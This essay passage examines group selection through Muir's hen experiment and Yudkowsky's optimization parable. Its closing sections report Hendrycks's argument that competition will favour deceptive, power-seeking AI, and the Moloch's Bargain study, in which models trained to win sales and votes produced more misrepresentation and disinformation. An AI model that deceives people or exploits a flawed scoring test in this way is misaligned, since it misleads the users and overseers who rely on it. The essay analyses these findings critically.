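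Group selection doesn't need relatives to work, and it can have the opposite result from individual selection. In the greedy hen example, a hen without the gene lays 30 fewer eggs, but her cage-mates lay 55 more. If they are her full sisters, their relatedness, r, is 0.5, and half of 55 is 27.5, which is less than the 30 she gives up. Breeding from the hens with the best individual records would therefore spread the greedy gene even in a cage of sisters, while breeding from the best cages would select against it whether or not the hens were related.

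Theorists still disagree about whether kin selection and group selection are fundamentally different. Laurent Lehmann and colleagues argued in 2007 that they are two ways of describing the same process, while *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* denies that the two frameworks are mathematically equivalent. The hen experiment can't settle this, because Muir caged hens with their relatives and selected whole families. His method can fairly be called group selection, and it worked so fast in large part because the hens in each cage were related.

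### How far the theory applies

The 2026 review cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Santostefano and colleagues as showing that social effects occur throughout the tree of life. These effects can be large. In *Plumage condition in laying hens* (2014), for the parts of the body where the researchers found social effects, effects other than the direct one made up 70% to 94% of the heritable variation in feather condition. But individual selection lowers the average only if the animals that do best also do enough harm to others, and they often don't.

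Ellen and colleagues list nine estimates of the direct-social correlation for pig traits. Six are positive, and none of the three negative ones is statistically significant. Where the correlation is zero or positive, breeding from the best individuals should raise the average, although counting social effects may raise it faster. In mink, the correlation for bite marks is 0.90, so animals genetically inclined to bite also get bitten more.

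Selecting on social effects doesn't always improve production either. Irene Camerlink and colleagues bred pigs for one generation from parents whose estimated social effects on growth were unusually good or bad. They expected the two groups of offspring to differ in growth by 14 g a day, but found no difference. The pigs bred for good social effects bit ears less and damaged fewer tails, however. The researchers had taken steps to limit harmful behaviour for the animals' welfare, and these steps may have hidden an effect on growth.

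Social effects are also hard to estimate. Ellen and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 250 to 500 groups, and a breeder who cages only full sisters together cannot separate direct from social effects. For the 2013 quail study, Muir and colleagues adjusted Muir's earlier estimates instead of making new ones, assuming a bias of about the size that another study had found. Errors in these estimates matter because the bracketed term, 6.6, is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the covariance were −1.7 instead of −1.2, the formula would predict a falling average.

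Group selection also increases inbreeding, because fewer families contribute to the next generation when a breeder keeps whole families. Useful gene variants disappear by chance, and inbreeding tends to harm the animals' performance. Muir and colleagues conclude that selecting whole families brings quick gains but can't be sustained. They recommend housing animals with relatives and then selecting individuals from many families, which keeps most of the benefit with less inbreeding.

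Some commercial hen breeding already came close to this by 2014. Ellen and colleagues, several of whom worked for breeding companies, report that breeders routinely judged cockerels on small groups of their daughters caged together. The records from such a cage include the hens' effects on one another, so they reflect total breeding value even if nobody calculates a social effect.

Ellen and colleagues also tried to reduce deaths from pecking within a company's normal operations. They housed the breeding candidates individually and selected them based on how long their relatives with intact beaks survived in family cages. In the three generations that included unselected hens for comparison, the hens bred for survival lived 13 days longer, 12 days less and 19 days longer than the unselected hens. The gains were modest because the company had to choose parents before most of the relatives'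 survival records were complete.

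## What the parable teaches about optimization

In *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, Yudkowsky uses the hens to argue that a breeder starts one particular process of selection, whose results depend on exactly what the breeder rewards, how strongly and for how long. He is responding to people who see a butterfly, credit evolution with the design, and conclude that evolution could design things for them too. He objects that they treat evolution as a single force that is either present or absent. Ten generations of 10% selection don't amount to the 3.85 billion years of natural selection behind the butterfly.

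*Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* describes a yeast experiment in which the same selection produced very different results under different conditions. Bozdag and colleagues selected yeast for larger clusters of cells over 600 rounds. Yeast growing without oxygen formed clusters about 20,000 times larger than before, big enough to see with the naked eye. Yeast that depended on oxygen formed clusters only six times larger.

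Yudkowsky's point about time is weaker. An evolutionary biologist objected in the comments that life took billions of years to become multicellular mainly because little had favoured it, and that primitive multicellular forms can evolve quickly under strong selection. The yeast supports this, though a millimetre-wide clump of yeast is far simpler than a butterfly.

### Three ways for selection to go wrong

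A breeder can measure the wrong thing. Someone who counts eggs but sells them by weight may get hens that lay more but smaller eggs. *The artificial life lesson* gives an example from computing. In 1994 Karl Sims, at Thinking Machines Corporation, wanted to evolve simulated creatures that walked, so he scored them on their average speed over the ground in ten seconds. Many became tall and rigid and fell over, which carried them forward fast enough to score well.

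A breeder can also measure the right thing but credit an individual with gains it took from others, which is what goes wrong in the parable. Counting each hen's eggs more accurately wouldn't help, because the bullying hen did lay the eggs counted as hers.

A breeder can select hens in one environment for use in another. The company that bred Muir's commercial line did this by testing each hen alone.

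One commenter on Yudkowsky's post summed up the lesson as "you get exactly what the fitness function you've written asks for", where the fitness function is the score used to decide who breeds. Another replied that breeders don't necessarily get even that, because those who asked for eggs would have got more with "fitness=eggs, vehicle=group instead of fitness=eggs, vehicle=individual". The vehicle is the unit the breeder keeps or rejects. Sims needed a better score, whereas the egg breeder in the parable can keep the same score and apply it to cages instead of hens.

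Yudkowsky blurred this distinction in an April 2009 essay on teaching people to reason well in groups, where he called individual selection a case of selecting on the wrong criterion. He was also more definite about the hens than in 2007, when he wrote that breeding from the best layer *may* produce the most dominant hen. In 2009 he wrote that it had produced such hens.

The essay describes a game in which four players pool their knowledge to answer questions such as how many Rhode Islands would fit into Alaska, while one secretly tries to mislead the rest. Yudkowsky suggested scoring whole groups in such exercises, then looking for people who are often in high-scoring ones. This is close to estimating a hen's total breeding value, since it counts both what a person knows and how she affects the others. The method would require many reshuffled groups, because any one group's score depends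 largely on its other members.

### Enron

Yudkowsky's other main example is Enron, the Texas energy-trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Its executive Jeff Skilling had employees ranked against each other and the lowest-ranked pushed out, a practice known as "rank and yank". Six months before the bankruptcy, John Greenwald described the ranking in Time's *Rank And Fire*. Twice a year, managers met behind closed doors for up to two days and sorted employees into five grades: 5% superior, 30% excellent, 30% strong, 20% satisfactory and 15% in need of improvement.

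Accounts differ on how many people Enron fired. Yudkowsky says it fired the bottom 10% each year. A case study from the Center for Ethical Organizational Cultures at Auburn University says the bottom 20% had to leave every six months, which would be about four times as many people. Boing Boing's *Documentary Enron* (2005) says managers had to give 10 to 15% of employees the lowest grade each year, which meant dismissal. It appeared two years before Yudkowsky's post and likens Skilling's system to "a genetic algorithm for people". It also reports that his favourite book was Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*.

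Yudkowsky quotes Adam Ierymenko, who compared Enron with the hens. Ierymenko argued that traders on a crowded floor could raise their own numbers by cheating or by gaming their colleagues. In his view, Enron therefore selected for aggression and dishonesty, and "actual productivity declined". He gives no measurements, and he says only that the gaming "probably" extended to fellow traders. The Auburn case study describes employees competing with rivals "at the next desk". If traders both cheated and gamed their colleagues, Enron had two problems. It used a wrong measure, which let traders gain by reporting false profits, and it gave credit to the wrong people, which let traders gain by taking colleagues' deals.

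A commenter objected that bad incentives explain Enron without any need for evolution. The stakes were so high that people cheated, and the company bore the cost of false profits instead of the trader. Another commenter replied that Skilling was running a selection process whether he realized it or not. His rankings were the selection criterion, and employees supplied the variation by changing their behaviour in whatever way most easily improved their ratings. Imitation could have the same effect, since a trick that earns one trader a bonus can spread to other traders without anyone losing a job.

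Both mechanisms could have operated, but incentives probably had the stronger effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, dismissing the bottom 10% raises the average rating of those who remain by only about 0.2 standard deviations, but a large bonus and the threat of dismissal affect everyone at once. That 0.2 is roughly the selection intensity of one round in Muir's 2013 quail experiment. New pay rules may be enough to repair a company if the only problem is bad incentives, but a company that has spent years driving out its honest traders also has to hire new ones.

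Neither mechanism by itself explains Enron's collapse, because senior executives carried out the accounting fraud that brought the company down. One commenter contrasted Enron with Goldman Sachs, where a controller's office of 1,100 people valued the bank's positions and won any dispute unless the traders could make a convincing case. Such an office makes false profits harder to report, but it doesn't stop traders from undermining their colleagues.

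### Why yields still rise

Another objection in the comments is that the hens are a special case. Breeders of cows, apples and wheat typically ignore social effects, and their yields rise every year anyway. The commenter added that Muir had designed his experiment to bring out the effect, using animals kept in unusually small cages. Yudkowsky himself notes that milk output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965 and had doubled again by 2007.

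This objection is largely right, and it fits Griffing's theory, in which competition can slow progress without reversing it. But rising yields don't show that social effects are unimportant, because a breeder who never tries another method can't tell what gains were missed. Egg counts from flocks with trimmed beaks also don't show how much damage the hens would do with intact beaks.

### When selecting groups goes wrong

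Selecting groups solves the problem of misplaced credit, but the breeder can still choose the wrong measure. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade selected groups of red flour beetles by their number of adults. Every 37 days, he chose the largest groups as parents in one treatment and the smallest in another. The beetles responded within three or four generations. In the lines selected for small groups, they evolved to eat eggs, according to Binghamton University. Yudkowsky writes in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* that the adults also ate larvae, "especially female larvae".

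Yudkowsky uses the beetles to argue against biologists such as Vero Wynne-Edwards, who believed that predators hold back their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, and that restrained groups would outlast greedy ones. In Yudkowsky's view, they started from an outcome they found beautiful and never asked what else would keep a group small. A low count of adults can result from either restraint or cannibalism. Wade got what he selected for, but the count would have been the wrong measure for anyone hoping for peaceful beetles. Muir's measure avoided this problem because hens that kill each other lower their cage's egg total.

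Yudkowsky also argues that the conditions for group selection to overcome individual selection are rare in nature. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they leave uneaten also feed the cubs of foxes that show no restraint. Restraint can spread only if C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>, where C is its cost to the fox, B is the benefit to its neighbours and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between neighbours. This is another form of Hamilton's rule, rb > c.

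He cites a simulation to show how strict the condition is. In it, altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3%, groups made up entirely of altruists are twice as fit as entirely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of those that die. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish individuals coexist. The altruists die out if the group size doubles to 50 or the fitness loss doubles to 6%.

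In their 2026 review, Marín and colleagues count 280 studies in support of selection at more than one level, 180 of them experimental and 100 in natural populations. That total doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because they count a study as support if it explicitly measured selection at different levels, even if individual selection was stronger. They searched for papers that used the terms "multilevel selection" or "group selection", and excluded 166 that offered such selection only as a possible explanation. Their total therefore can't show how common group selection is.

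The review's comparison of 21 field studies is more informative, because these studies estimated the strength of selection on both individuals and groups. In some, individual selection was much stronger. But in wild jewelweed, a flowering plant, group selection on size was stronger than individual selection and worked in the opposite direction. So the conditions do sometimes occur in nature, at least for a trait like size. This result doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's calculation, which concerns restraint that lowers an individual's own fitness and also benefits its competitors.

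### Evolution on computers

In 2007 Yudkowsky had a low opinion of evolutionary algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the best. He accepted that they had produced a radio antenna better than a human design. But he thought they could not handle designs with more than about 57 elements, because there were too many possible combinations, and that they rarely did better than search methods not inspired by biology. He was thankful for this weakness because a fast and powerful version of evolution would be amoral.

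AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, avoids much of this difficulty by using language models to propose changes. The models rewrite parts of a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

Yudkowsky's estimate of what evolutionary search can do is therefore out of date, but the reason fits his broader argument. The strength of a selection process depends on its set-up, and informed changes need far fewer trials than random ones. People still have to write the test for such a system. If the test has a flaw, a program can win by exploiting it, as Sims's falling creatures did.

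### Will competition make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems, an argument Boudry and Friederich summarise and reply to in *The Selfish Machine*. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and offspring resemble their parents. He argues that AI systems meet all three, since they differ, people adopt some more widely than others, and new systems keep features of old ones. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective systems to beat their rivals, and he expects these systems to "be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

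Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by not breeding from aggressive ones, so the conditions alone don't predict selfishness. Developers decide which AI systems to release and copy, which makes AI more like a domestic animal than a wild one. Competition between companies doesn't have to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines that neglect safety.

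They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its designers poorly understand its inner workings. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources could evolve as wild animals do, and would be dangerous.

The commercial hens show a weakness in the comparison with domestication. People controlled their breeding completely, yet the hens had the worst mortality in Muir's trial. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", but their main examples are fighting dogs and military AI, which people make dangerous on purpose. Nobody bred the commercial hens to be violent, but breeders tested them in single cages, where they had no other hens to attack. Dog breeders can see a dog bite, but control over breeding offers little protection against faults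 that the tests can't show.

The forum post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also argues for the comparison with breeding. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a model during training. The post argues that dogs adapted to the environments people actually built for them, and that language models likewise learn behaviour suited to the situations they met in training. Muir's hen experiment suggests this is only partly reassuring, since behaviour that suits the training environment may fail elsewhere.

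### Training models to beat their rivals

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers reward language models for winning. They gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: selling products, campaigning for candidates and posting about news stories. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred and discarded the other.

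In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of the messages. Another language model then checked the trained model's messages about new items for problems. These are the results of the second version:

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
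| Election disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social-media disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social-media disinformation, which fell. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. El and Zou's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation, for example, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Two of their other headline comparisons combine results from different runs. One pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method. The other pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

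The link between winning and deceiving is also weaker than these comparisons suggest. In the simpler version of the training, Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate against the untrained model improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Comparing it with an untrained model also can't separate the effect of choosing winners from the effect of further training. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would serve the same purpose as Muir's unselected control.

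The experiment mainly illustrates the problem of using the wrong measure, since the simulated people rewarded appeal rather than accuracy. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. Selecting in one environment for use in another was less of a problem, at least for sales. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. The experiment didn't misplace credit the way the parable does, because a false claim about a watch case misleads the buyer but doesn't make the rival's message worse. To reproduce the pecking, researchers would have to let each model interfere with the other's work.
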